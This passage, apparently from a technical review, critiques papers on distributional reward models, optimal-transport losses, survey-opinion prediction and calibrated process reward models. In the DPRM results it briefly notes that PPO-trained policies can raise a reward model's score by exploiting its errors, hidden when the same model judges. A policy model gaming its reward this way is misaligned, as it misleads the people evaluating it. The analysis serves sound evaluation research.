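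DPRM doesn't always give a higher reward to the response that more people favour in the ordinary sense, although a related proposition claims that it does. Suppose everyone puts one response in category 2, while 80% put another in category 1 and 20% put it in category 6. The first response has an expected reward of 0.5 and the second only 0.2, even though 80% of people rate the second higher. The proof assumes that the favoured response is the one closer to the ideal, which is what it is supposed to show. Putting so much weight on harm may well be right for a chatbot, but the designers chose that weight when they set the rewards, and a majority of the population might disagree with it.

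### The results

Li and colleagues compared the policies by having DPRM itself predict how people would rate each policy's responses to new prompts. The table shows the average predicted share of ratings in the best and worst categories. The ± figures are presumably standard deviations across responses. The last column shows the result of applying the paper's rewards to the average shares in all six categories.

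| Policy | Reward model | Helpful, harmless (%) | Not helpful, harmful (%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | None (no PPO) | 23.5 ± 11.0 | 3.9 ± 10.3 | 0.26 |
| | Bradley–Terry | 24.2 ± 11.4 | 3.6 ± 9.5 | 0.24 |
| | DPRM, cross-entropy | 28.7 ± 11.8 | 1.8 ± 6.4 | 0.43 |
| | DPRM, W | 28.0 ± 11.5 | 1.9 ± 6.4 | 0.40 |
| | DPRM, OT | 30.0 ± 11.6 | 1.7 ± 6.1 | 0.41 |
| OPT 6.7B | None (no PPO) | 26.5 ± 13.2 | 3.4 ± 9.1 | 0.32 |
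| | Bradley–Terry | 24.7 ± 11.0 | 3.1 ± 8.2 | 0.30 |
| | DPRM, cross-entropy | 27.9 ± 11.8 | 2.6 ± 8.7 | 0.39 |
| | DPRM, W | 26.3 ± 12.1 | 2.9 ± 8.7 | 0.34 |
| | DPRM, OT | 28.3 ± 13.0 | 2.3 ± 7.1 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | DPRM, cross-entropy | 36.0 ± 15.7 | 1.0 ± 4.3 | 0.55 |
| | DPRM, W | 33.2 ± 14.4 | 0.2 ± 2.8 | 0.58 |
| | DPRM, OT | 37.6 ± 15.2 | 0.2 ± 4.0 | 0.62 |

The OT version has the largest share in the best category for all three policies. Its lead over cross-entropy is 1.3, 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points. If the researchers used 500 prompts, as they did in another test, and the two sets of responses are independent, the standard error of each difference would be between 0.7 and 1.0 points. None of the leads would reach two standard errors. For the smallest policy, expected reward, which PPO optimizes, is slightly higher with cross-entropy than with OT.

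The advantage over Bradley–Terry on the OPT models is much larger, at 5.8 and 3.6 points. But the Bradley–Terry policies have a lower expected reward than the same models without PPO. Either they are a weak baseline, or the Bradley–Terry reward model learned to reward something that DPRM doesn't measure. DPRM also learned from a strong commercial model's detailed ratings, which contain information that pairwise choices don't, so better data alone could explain the gain. The gain also isn't universal. With Llama, 1.0% of ratings were in the worst category for the cross-entropy version, compared with 0.33% for Bradley–Terry.

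Using DPRM as the judge favours the policies trained on it. The paper doesn't specify which version was the judge, but if it was the OT version, the OT policy was trained to raise the same scores used in the comparison. PPO can raise a reward model's score by exploiting its mistakes, and scoring the responses with the same model won't reveal this. A lead of about one point is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the responses.

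The W results add to the doubt. If W is a different transport loss from OT, then one transport loss did slightly better than cross-entropy on the 6.7B model and another did clearly worse. If W and OT are the same loss, the gaps between them show how much results vary between training runs, and those gaps are larger than most of the differences between OT and cross-entropy.

In a second test, the commercial language model again played various characters and, for each of 500 prompts, picked the best of five responses, one from each policy. The three DPRM versions together won about 70% of the time, compared with the 60% expected by chance for three policies out of five. The OT version won most often. Randomizing the order of the responses and instructing the judge to disregard length removed some common sources of bias. However, the same model and method produced the training targets and judged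 the results. The test is a reasonable check that the policies learned to please the simulated population, but not that the simulation resembles real people.

Human judges who had no part in making the targets would provide a better test. An appendix includes instructions for people ranking responses by helpfulness and harmlessness.

The paper doesn't report how many people judged. Two or three judges could produce a reliable result about their own tastes, but evaluating a method meant to represent a whole population requires a broader panel.

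Li and colleagues' central claim about the OT loss is that it gives more accurate predictions of the preference distribution. Even a convincing human preference for the OT policy would not test this claim. They could have tested it with the simulated ratings they already had, just by comparing each version's predictions with the targets for responses left out of training. Reporting both $W_1$ and KL would have shown the trade-offs between the losses.

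### Later reward models

No independent replication of DPRM seems to have appeared by October 2026. In the closest work, *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a video reward model on squared error plus a Wasserstein loss, using 8,799 generated videos that four people each rated on nine aspects of quality. They say the loss aligns the model with the distribution of human preferences, but their procedure first removes most of the disagreement. They treat ratings as reliable if all four people agree, or if one person differs from the most common rating by at most one point. A model trained on those videos then gives every other video a single new score.

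The target for each video is therefore one point. For a single aspect of quality with a target score of $y$, a prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has

$$W_2^2=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

which is lowest when the model predicts no spread at all. The Wasserstein loss here pushes the model towards certainty, so it can't teach the model where people disagree. Video generators trained with the calibrated scores averaged 1.4 to 2.1 points higher on seven quality measures than those trained with the raw ratings. That comparison supports cleaning the labels and doesn't test the transport loss.

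Other recent papers use optimal transport for different reward-modelling problems. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses a single rating for each response, and *APLOT* (2025) uses binary choices between two responses, so unlike DPRM, neither matches the spread of ratings for each response.

Research on predicting reward distributions has continued without DPRM's loss. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides these models into those that predict a mean and a variance, those that predict shares of categories, as DPRM does, and those that combine several reward models. It takes the first approach, predicting a normal distribution for each response, and uses coarse quality labels to determine what pairwise choices leave undetermined. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also learns from pairs, by minimising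 the negative log probability that a random score for the chosen response exceeds a random score for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which every score distribution has the same fixed shape.

Developers can also keep more of the detail in human judgments without predicting a distribution. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, train on graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "tied", which binary datasets discard or round off. Their method assumes that the grades are right on average across raters, even if individual raters are wrong.

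Standard benchmarks are unlikely to show whether any of this helps predict disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares a more flexible way of representing reward distributions with earlier distributional models and scalar ones on five public benchmarks. These benchmarks mainly test whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score, and a model can do that perfectly while predicting the wrong spread of ratings for every response.

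## Do models of opinions and ratings need a Wasserstein loss to do well on Wasserstein distance?

Unlike standard reward-model benchmarks, research on survey answers measures how well a model predicts disagreement, usually with $W_1$. Yet several models in this field learn from KL or cross-entropy, and $W_1$ is used only for evaluation. This seems to hurt their $W_1$ very little. When Suh and colleagues trained the same model with each loss, its $W_1$ on held-out data was about the same. The training target mattered far more than the loss, since models that learned the full distribution of answers did much better than models that learned only the most popular answer.

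### Why opinion research uses $W_1$

Santurkar and colleagues chose $W_1$ because survey options usually have an order, and several later projects on their dataset, OpinionQA, have kept it. The same formula also gives the distance between two groups of people, which can be compared with a model's distance from the public. On most topics, the nine language models they tested were about as far from the US public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

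Early models tuned on human feedback often put nearly all their probability on one answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%. It scored between 0.66 and 0.72 on alignment, where 1 is a perfect match, for five groups ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The older model ada, which had no such tuning, scored between 0.79 and 0.82.

Ada's scores are less impressive than they look. On the 500 contentious OpinionQA questions that Suh and colleagues used, spreading probability evenly over the options gives a distance of 0.178, or a score of about 0.82. The two sets of questions differ, but a model can evidently score around 0.8 by hedging. (This assumes that their distances, like the alignment score, are divided by the length of the scale. Their printed formula omits the division, but the numbers are too small without it. On one four-option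 question about education spending, an even spread has a $W_1$ of 0.88 before the division and 0.29 after it.)

Accuracy at predicting the most popular answer is a poor substitute for a distance between distributions. Suh and colleagues tested a system called Modular Pluralism, in which models trained on text from different communities each answer the question and another model chooses among their answers. It got the most popular answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for ordinary prompting. But its $W_1$ was 0.285, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability.

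### Survey models trained with KL and cross-entropy

Suh and colleagues built a training dataset called SubPOP from 3,229 Pew questions. It gives the answers of 22 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as region, education, religion and party, for a total of about 70,000 target distributions. The model reads the question and a description of the group, and the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters are its prediction. The loss is forward KL. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

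They tested the models on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average $W_1$ over questions and groups, where lower is better.

| Model | OpinionQA, prompting only | OpinionQA, after training | GSS, prompting only | GSS, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
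| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

On OpinionQA, training cut the distance by 32% to 40%. The abstract's figure of up to 46% doesn't follow from these averages. Just resampling the respondents produces a distance of 0.031 on OpinionQA and 0.033 on the GSS, which is the sampling floor. Training Llama-2-7B closed about 47% of the gap between prompting and this floor on OpinionQA. More data would probably narrow the gap further, but slowly. A quarter of the training data gave roughly three quarters of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07.

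A model could lower its average distance by predicting the general public's answers for every group. To check for this, Suh and colleagues put one education level in the prompt and compared the prediction with the real answers of people at another level. The trained model's mismatch grew with the difference in education, much as the mismatch between the real groups' answers does. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

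They also compared training targets while keeping the model the same. Training on only the most popular answer gave a $W_1$ of 0.163 on OpinionQA, barely better than the 0.173 from prompting. Repeating each answer in proportion to its share gave 0.110 with 50 copies per question and 0.107 with 100, and the exact shares gave 0.106. The researchers say rounding can't explain the advantage of exact shares over copies, but they estimate that it can shift a share by 0.01 with 50 copies and 0.005 with 100, and both are larger than the differences in $W_1$. We expect the two approaches to do about equally well, since they have the same average cross-entropy.

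In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo got a similar result with a much smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B. Jo trained it with cross-entropy on 70% of OpinionQA's questions and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The mean $W_1$ was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model over the whole dataset.

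The alternative was temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen to minimise $W_1$. A single temperature for all questions gave a $W_1$ of 0.17. A separate temperature for each question gave 0.11, but finding it requires the true answers, so this method can't be used on new questions. Among the methods that can, cross-entropy training therefore did better on $W_1$ than a temperature fitted to $W_1$. This is probably because training, unlike a temperature, can change which answers the model favours on each question.

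### Changing only the loss

None of those results compares the losses directly. Suh and colleagues did this by training Llama-2-7B on 90% of OpinionQA, once with forward KL and once with $W_1$, and tracking both measures on the other 10%. Validation $W_1$ settled at a similar level with either loss, but validation KL was higher after training with $W_1$. They used KL for their main experiments, partly because it also works when the options have no order.

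The paper shows these results only as curves, so a small difference could be hard to see. Still, the two losses should nearly tie on large surveys, because they have the same minimum when the target is known exactly, and a poll with many respondents estimates the target closely. The bias that $W_1$ has with three or five ratings per item is negligible with hundreds.

The distance between answers can also have only a limited effect on survey questions, because they have few options. OpinionQA questions have at most five. With two options, distance makes no difference, and with four, moving probability to the far end of the scale adds at most three times as much to the Wasserstein distance as moving it one step.

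The remaining advantage of a $W_1$ loss should come from questions where the model is unsure of the true shares. The best prediction for these questions is the median of the plausible shares under $W_1$ and their mean under KL. If the plausible shares are spread symmetrically, as when approval is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, a prediction of 50% is optimal for both losses. The benefit is modest even in the earlier lopsided example, where the model couldn't tell the items apart and approval was 90% on 60% of them and 10% on the rest. The average $W_1$ there is 0.32 for the median and 0.38 for the mean.

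The test may also have favored the $W_1$ loss, because it started from a base model whose predictions were fairly spread out. The chat version of Llama-2-7B puts so much probability on single answer letters that its initial $W_1$ on OpinionQA is 0.308. Training with KL on SubPOP reduced this to 0.109. A $W_1$ loss might train much more slowly from the same start, since its gradient nearly vanishes when a model is confidently wrong, but Suh and colleagues didn't try it.

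### Models that predict the spread of ratings

A judge is a language model that rates answers, summaries or other text in place of a person. Its usual output is a single rating. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges to match the distribution of human ratings $p$ instead. Their loss combines KL with cross-entropy on the majority label $r$:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+(1-\alpha)\,H(r,q)$$

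They describe the second term as a way to stabilise training, but it also changes the best prediction. Both terms are linear in their targets apart from a constant, so the sum is lowest at $q=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r$. With their preferred $\alpha=0.8$, the best prediction for a response that 70% of raters approve is 76%.

Another part of the method counteracts this. Because the human shares come from a few raters, each training step replaces $p$ with a nearby distribution that the model currently predicts worse. If the model predicts too much approval, the replacement has less approval than the recorded votes, which pulls the prediction back down. With an exact search over the method's chosen range, the best prediction in this example returns to 71%. In practice the method takes five small steps towards the worst case, so the correction is probably weaker.

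The table shows forward KL on two of the paper's four datasets, for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, and SummEval contains 1-to-5 ratings of news summaries.

| Training | MNLI | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 4.94 |
| Majority label only | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Full method | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Full method without the KL term | 0.78 | 0.75 |
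| Full method without the majority-label term | 0.23 | 0.54 |

As with surveys, most of the improvement over majority labels comes from giving the model the full distribution. Accuracy hardly changed. On SummEval, it was 45.8% with majority labels and 46.6% with the full method. Chen and colleagues report only KL and accuracy, neither of which measures how far the judges misplaced ratings along the scale.

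Developers can also improve a judge's predictions without changing its weights. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, add a correction to the judge's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. If $h$ is the hidden state for an item $x$, the corrected version is

$$h'=h+\alpha\,V a(x)$$

Here $V$ contains a few directions, eight on most datasets, in which the hidden state can move. A small linear model takes the hidden state and the judge's original rating scores and outputs the coefficients $a(x)$, which set how far the hidden state moves in each direction. The factor $\alpha$ scales the whole correction. The rest of the network then runs as usual. The loss is cross-entropy for unordered labels and the ranked probability score for ordered ratings, which is the Cramér distance to each individual rating.

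Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 14 benchmarks, 11 of them with ordered ratings. Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which does not depend on their order. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the average distance was 0.565 before any correction, 0.377 with the best method that adjusts only the judge's output probabilities, and 0.352 with steering. The average rank correlation between the predicted mean rating and the human mean rose from 0.449 to 0.579.

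A larger improvement is possible in principle. When the researchers used each test item's own ratings to find its best correction, changing a single layer reduced the distance to 0.179, or to 0.241 when they restricted the correction to eight directions. The main difficulty is therefore predicting which correction an unseen item needs.

Lyu and colleagues also reimplemented Chen and colleagues' method, which trains about 88 times as many parameters as steering. Its average Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.338, slightly lower than steering's. It also had a better ranked probability score on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, 0.616 against about 0.644, although only steering was trained on that score. Here, too, training more of the model seems to have mattered more than using an order-aware loss.

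### Ranked probability score against cross-entropy

In a second direct comparison, Lyu and colleagues replaced the ranked probability score with cross-entropy on the ordered ratings and kept the rest of the method fixed. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance for each judge.

| Judge | Cross-entropy | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.385 |
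| Gemma-2-9B | 0.387 | 0.367 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.357 | 0.341 |

The ranked probability score gave the lower distance in 39 of 42 comparisons, and 30 of those differences were statistically significant. Lyu and colleagues conclude that it is the better default for ordered ratings.

But most of these items have only three raters, and the average Jensen–Shannon distance to such small samples can favour the wrong prediction, just as $W_1$ does. If 85% of people approve a response and three of them vote, a prediction of 85% approval has an average distance of 0.22 from the recorded votes, compared with 0.15 for a prediction of unanimous approval. A loss that produces predictions with too little spread could therefore score better in this comparison.

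The average ranked probability score on individual ratings doesn't have this bias, and the difference it measures is much smaller. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on the ranked probability score gave better scores on 8 of the 11 ordered benchmarks, by an average of 0.002. If raters are independent, their disagreement adds the same amount to both scores, so 0.002 is also the difference in Cramér distance from the population. For comparison, moving 4.5% of the probability by one step produces a Cramér distance of about 0.002.

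Results on unordered labels also suggest that order isn't the whole explanation. When Lyu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the Brier score on three datasets with such labels, the Jensen–Shannon distance fell on all three, by 0.025 on one with five raters per item and by 0.004 on each of the others. The Brier score on individual labels improved on only one of the three. Squaring the errors may explain part of the gain. Smoothing is another possible cause, because the researchers' cross-entropy target mixes each item's votes with the average votes in the training data, which could make predictions too broad.

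This experiment doesn't include a $W_1$ loss or report $W_1$, so it can't confirm or contradict the result from surveys. It suggests that a Cramér loss is at least as good as cross-entropy for these judges, with a small benefit on the measure that favors neither loss.

### $W_1$ as a reward for the policy

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, used $W_1$ in training without treating it as a loss. Their policy reads a survey question and writes its predicted shares as text, such as "0.65,0.20,0.10,0.05". A program reads the numbers and computes a reward for each group $g$ of respondents:

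$$r_g=1-\frac{W_1(y,\hat p_g)}{K-1}$$

where $y$ is the written prediction, $\hat p_g$ is the group's target and $K$ is the number of options. The group rewards are then combined into one number for PPO, with a 15% weight on whether the output has the right format.

With a loss, training differentiates $W_1$ and learns how a small change in each probability would affect it. PPO only needs the value of the reward. It is a refinement of a method that uses the identity

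$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for the text $y$. The derivative on the right is of the policy's probability of writing $y$, so the reward itself can have kinks or depend on rounded numbers.

Suppose 70% of a group approve, and the policy writes 90% in half its attempts and 80% in the other half. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.9, so training makes the policy more likely to write 80%. Training doesn't directly teach it that 70% would be better still, so it may have to write something closer to 70% by chance before it can improve further. This method avoids the weak softmax gradient of a $W_1$ loss, but the policy can get stuck if it never samples a good answer.

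The prompt refers to "a typical group" without naming one, so a single prediction has to serve every group. If the groups' rewards are combined by a plain average, the best prediction is the median of the groups' cumulative shares at each point on the scale. For example, if three groups approve at 80% and two at 20%, the best prediction is 80%, and the answers of the two dissenting groups don't affect it. APPA counters this by giving more weight to groups whose recent rewards have been low. If two groups' recent rewards average 0.9 and 0.8, the second gets 73% of the weight. Once the rewards are nearly equal, APPA goes back to a plain average.

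On OpinionQA, the average reward for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.681 before training to 0.859 with plain averaging and 0.872 with APPA. The lowest group's score rose from 0.561 to 0.824 with plain averaging and 0.841 with APPA. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, training only on the worst-off group's reward gave a higher average than APPA, 0.823 against 0.78.

These scores don't show how well the policy matches real opinions, because the targets $\hat p_g$ are another model's predictions of each group's answers. Srewa and colleagues used the same predictions for training and testing, so if that model misjudges a group, the policy learns the error and scores well for it. The supervised baseline, which reached only 0.722, learned a single majority label for all groups together, so the comparison doesn't show whether a $W_1$ reward is better than cross-entropy on the full shares.

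On a second dataset of international surveys, the researchers based the reward on Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. The $W_1$ score for Llama-3.2-3B still rose, from 0.745 to 0.899, so it again improved without being used in training. However, $W_1$ is hard to interpret on this dataset because most of the questions have unordered options.

### What a good average can hide

Suh and colleagues report that training improved predictions for all 22 groups by similar proportions. The remaining errors vary more between groups. The table shows $W_1$ on OpinionQA for five groups, with each group's share of respondents in one 2021 survey.

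| Group | Share of respondents | Sampling floor | Llama-2-7B, prompting only | Llama-2-7B, after training | Llama-3-70B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.1% | 0.012 | 0.176 | 0.097 | 0.084 |
| Black | 9.6% | 0.031 | 0.151 | 0.102 | 0.085 |
| Jewish | 2.0% | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.124 | 0.115 |
| Hindu | 0.9% | 0.079 | 0.211 | 0.160 | 0.157 |
| Muslim | 0.7% | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.159 | 0.144 |

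Sampling error in the targets accounts for part of the higher distance for small groups. Suh and colleagues allow for this by measuring how far training closes the gap between prompting and the floor. For Llama-2-7B, training closed 48% of the gap for white respondents and 39% for Hindu respondents.

Subtracting the floor probably understates the model's error on small groups, because independent errors partly cancel instead of adding up. If the model's errors and the sampling errors are independent and roughly normal, their squares add. Training would then have reduced the model's own error by 45%, to about 0.096, for white respondents and by 29%, to about 0.139, for Hindu respondents. This correction is rough, but it suggests that training helped the groups less equally than the published percentages imply.

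Small groups barely affect a score for the whole population. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the population, leaving it out changes the population's distribution, measured in $W_1$, by exactly $w$ times the distance between that group and everyone else. On a scale of length 1, ignoring Muslim respondents entirely would add at most 0.007 to a model's $W_1$, even if they disagreed completely with everyone else. Suh and colleagues average over 22 groups and give each the same weight, but an extra error of 0.06 for one group still raises that average by less than 0.003.

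Rare answers can disappear in the same way. On a four-option question, moving a rare answer's 2% probability to the next option adds less than 0.007 to the score, well below the sampling floor. KL is more sensitive to these errors, which could be why training with $W_1$ left Suh and colleagues' model with a higher KL at a similar $W_1$, though they don't report which answers caused the difference. Reporting both measures and the sampling floor for each group would make such errors much easier to find.

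## Can optimal transport calibrate continuous reward scores?

Survey answers and ratings fall into a few fixed categories, but many reward models output a number that can take any value. Optimal transport can help correct these scores too, but the network learns a map from one set of values to another instead of using transport as a loss. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses such a map to correct estimates of how likely a half-finished maths solution is to succeed. With the best of three reward models, the corrected estimates were much more accurate than the raw scores, and usually more accurate than those from a simple form of quantile regression. But the experiments don't show that transport caused the improvement, and with the weaker reward models the correction sometimes made the scores worse.

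### Reward models that output a range

A quantile reward model outputs several quantiles of a response's reward instead of one score. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, built one on top of an existing Llama-3 8B reward model, whose weights stayed fixed. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty and code style, 19 linear layers estimate the quantiles from 5% to 95%, using the pinball loss. A small network then reads the prompt and gives each attribute $m$ a weight $g_m$, and the quantiles of the final reward are

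$$Q(\tau)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau)$$

Averaging quantiles combines scores as if the same raters gave the high scores on every attribute. The result is not generally a mixture of the attributes' distributions, although Dorka calls it one. Suppose half the raters give a response 0 for helpfulness and half give it 1, the harmlessness scores split the same way, and the two attributes have equal weight. If the same people give both high scores, the combined rewards are half 0s and half 1s. If the people who find the response helpful are the ones who find it harmful, everyone's combined reward is 0.5. The formula gives half 0s and half 1s in both cases, so it gets the average reward right but can overstate how much people disagree.

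A developer can use the range to avoid responses that some people would hate. Li and colleagues' policy learned only from the average reward, but Dorka replaces the average with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big]$$

which gives low rewards extra weight. With $\lambda=2$, a response that everyone gives 0.5 gets −0.37, and one that half give 0 and half give 1 gets −0.57, although their averages are equal. Dorka trained one policy on this measure and another on the average. The first ended with higher values for the quantiles from 5% to 25%, at a similar average reward. However, the reward model that trained the policies also measured the results, so they don't show that people would find fewer responses terrible.

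On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the quantile model scored 91.2 and ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one value per attribute, scored 90.8. Neither experiment checks whether 10% of ratings fall below the predicted 10% quantile. Dorka also does not train on conflicting annotations of the same response, leaving that to future work, so the predicted range may partly reflect differences between responses that the fixed model does not distinguish. *RewardUQ* (2026) proposes a more direct test for models that predict a lower and an upper bound on a preference probability. The test separately measures how far the lower bounds are too high and the upper bounds too low.

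### Estimating the chance of success

A process reward model scores a solution step by step. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, treat the score as an estimate of the probability that a language model will reach the right answer by continuing from that step. This probability depends on which language model continues, but the reward model usually has no information about which one it is. The researchers found that even strong process reward models overestimated this probability, especially when the language model was weak or the problems were hard.

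Each language model wrote eight solutions to every question, then eight completions from each step of each solution. The share of a step's completions that reached the right answer was its recorded success rate, an estimate of the true chance of success. The target distribution therefore consists of success rates, not human judgments. Each partial solution has one true chance of success, and the spread represents uncertainty about that chance, plus noise from using only eight completions.

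Correct probabilities matter when a developer decides how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For $C=0.99$, a success probability of 0.5 calls for 7 samples and one of 0.05 calls for 90. A reward model that mistakes the second for 0.9 would ask for only 2, which gives less than a 10% chance of a correct answer.

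The range of $p$ matters as well as its average. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Its average is 0.5, but 7 samples would contain a correct answer only 76% of the time. Park and colleagues put a low quantile into the formula, usually the 10% quantile, which is 0.1 here and gives 44 samples. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of success over the predicted distribution and choose the smallest number of samples that brings this average to at least $C$, which is 38 here.

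### From raw scores to success rates

The simplest transport map ignores everything except the raw score. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses one to put rewards on a standard scale:

$$T(r)=\Phi^{-1}(F(r))$$

where $F(r)$ is the share of scores at or below $r$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of a standard normal distribution. A score higher than 84% of the others becomes about 1. Among all maps that produce a normal distribution, this one moves the scores by the least total squared distance, because it keeps them in order.

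A map of this kind from raw scores to success rates would match the pooled distribution even if the scores were random, so it could still be wrong about individual solutions. Ma and colleagues therefore make the map depend on the reward model's hidden state $h$, which carries information about the question and the solution so far. They adapt a method from *Supervised Training of Conditional Monge Maps* (Bunne, Krause and Cuturi, 2022) that learns a different transport map for each context, for example to predict how cells respond to different treatments. For a given $h$, the map is the quantile function $Q(u\mid h)$, which turns a level $u$ between 0 and 1 into the success rate at that level.

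The paper describes the map's input as the raw score, which doesn't fit this result. The reward model computes its score from the hidden state, so each $h$ gives only one score. No map can send a single point to several values, as Makkuva, Taghvaei and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal transport mapping via input convex neural networks*. In one dimension, the transport map equals the target's quantile function only when its input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (2022) sets up its network this way, with the quantile level as an input.

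Training looks for the map with the lowest transport cost among those that produce the right distribution, and that cost need not be zero. If the success rate for some $h$ is always 0.3, the correct map sends every level to 0.3, and the average squared distance from level to success rate is 0.12. The cost is used only to select the map, whereas training with a $W_1$ loss between two histograms reduces the cost itself and discards the transport plan.

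### The two networks

Let $U$ be a random level and $S$ a recorded success rate. Expanding the square gives

$$\tfrac12(U-S)^2=\tfrac12U^2+\tfrac12S^2-US$$

The averages of the first two terms are the same for every map that produces the right distribution, so the cheapest map has the largest average $US$. Makkuva and colleagues turn this into a contest between two functions, $f$ and $g$. With a hidden state added, it is

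$$\max_f\,\min_g\;\Big\{-\mathbb{E}\,f(S,h)-\mathbb{E}\big[U\,g'(U,h)-f(g'(U,h),h)\big]\Big\}$$

where $g'$ is the derivative with respect to the level, and is also the map. We can think of $f$ as a price for each success rate. For each level $U$, $g$ chooses the rate $s$ that makes $Us-f(s,h)$ as large as possible, so higher levels have more reason to pay for high rates. Training raises the price of rates that the map chooses more often than they occur in the data, and lowers the price of rates it chooses too rarely. The two sides balance when the map produces the real distribution. (The formula that Ma and colleagues print for training $f$ has $g$ in its first term. Taken literally, it would let $f$ lower its loss without limit, so this is probably a misprint.)

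Each hidden state has only one recorded success rate. Solving a separate transport problem for each state would map every quantile level to that rate and learn no spread, which is the same bias $W_1$ has with one rating per item. Sharing the two networks across all partial solutions lets similar states pool their rates. Networks that could memorise every state would lose this benefit, so the researchers first use another small network to compress the hidden state, which contains thousands of numbers. They also stop training early, when the share of held-out success rates below each predicted quantile is closest to that quantile's level.

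The map is monotone because $g$ is convex in $u$. The slope of a convex function never falls, so $g'(u,h)$ never decreases as the level rises. A simple network with this property is

$$g(u,h)=\sum_j w_j(h)\,\log\!\big(1+e^{a_j(h)u+b_j(h)}\big),\qquad w_j(h)\ge 0$$

Each term is convex in $u$, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. Deeper networks remain convex if the weights between layers are non-negative and the activation functions are convex and non-decreasing. *Neural Optimal Transport Meets Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the layer equations for a version in which these constraints apply only to $u$, so the output can depend on the context in any way.

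If a developer fits each quantile separately, the quantiles can end up in the wrong order. Suppose $t$ is one feature of the hidden state, and the fitted 40% and 50% quantiles are $0.30+0.10t$ and $0.34+0.05t$. They are in the right order at $t=0$, but at $t=2$ they are 0.50 and 0.44, and a real distribution's 40% quantile can't exceed its 50% quantile. These lines cross at $t=0.8$, and any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere.

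There are other ways to avoid this. Sorting the predicted quantiles removes the crossings, and a network that takes the level as an input, as implicit quantile networks do, can predict the quantile at any level without retraining. A developer could also train the same convex network with the pinball loss. Ma and colleagues don't test that combination. Their quantile baseline is a single linear layer on the same hidden states, so their results can't separate the benefit of transport from the benefit of a larger, monotone network.

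### Results with the strongest reward model

The researchers corrected the scores that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave to solutions by six language models. They trained on 80% of a set of 500 competition-style maths problems and kept the rest for validation. The harder test set was AIME24-25, problems from a selective American school competition.

If $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance of success for partial solution $i$ and $y_i$ is the recorded rate, the Brier score is the average squared error:

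$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

The positive Brier score counts only overestimates. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins, here 12 of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the average success rate:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalises failing to tell good partial solutions from bad ones. Lower is better for all three. The table shows the average reduction relative to the raw scores.

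| Measure | MATH500, transport | MATH500, quantile regression | AIME, transport | AIME, quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 43.6% | 24.7% | 65.9% | 46.9% |
| Positive Brier score | 55.5% | 48.2% | 66.8% | 47.9% |
| ECE | 69.5% | 47.1% | 51.6% | 25.2% |

The transport map's average pinball loss over 11 quantile levels was also lower than quantile regression's, by 37.3% on MATH500 and 34.2% on AIME.

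### Is the comparison fair?

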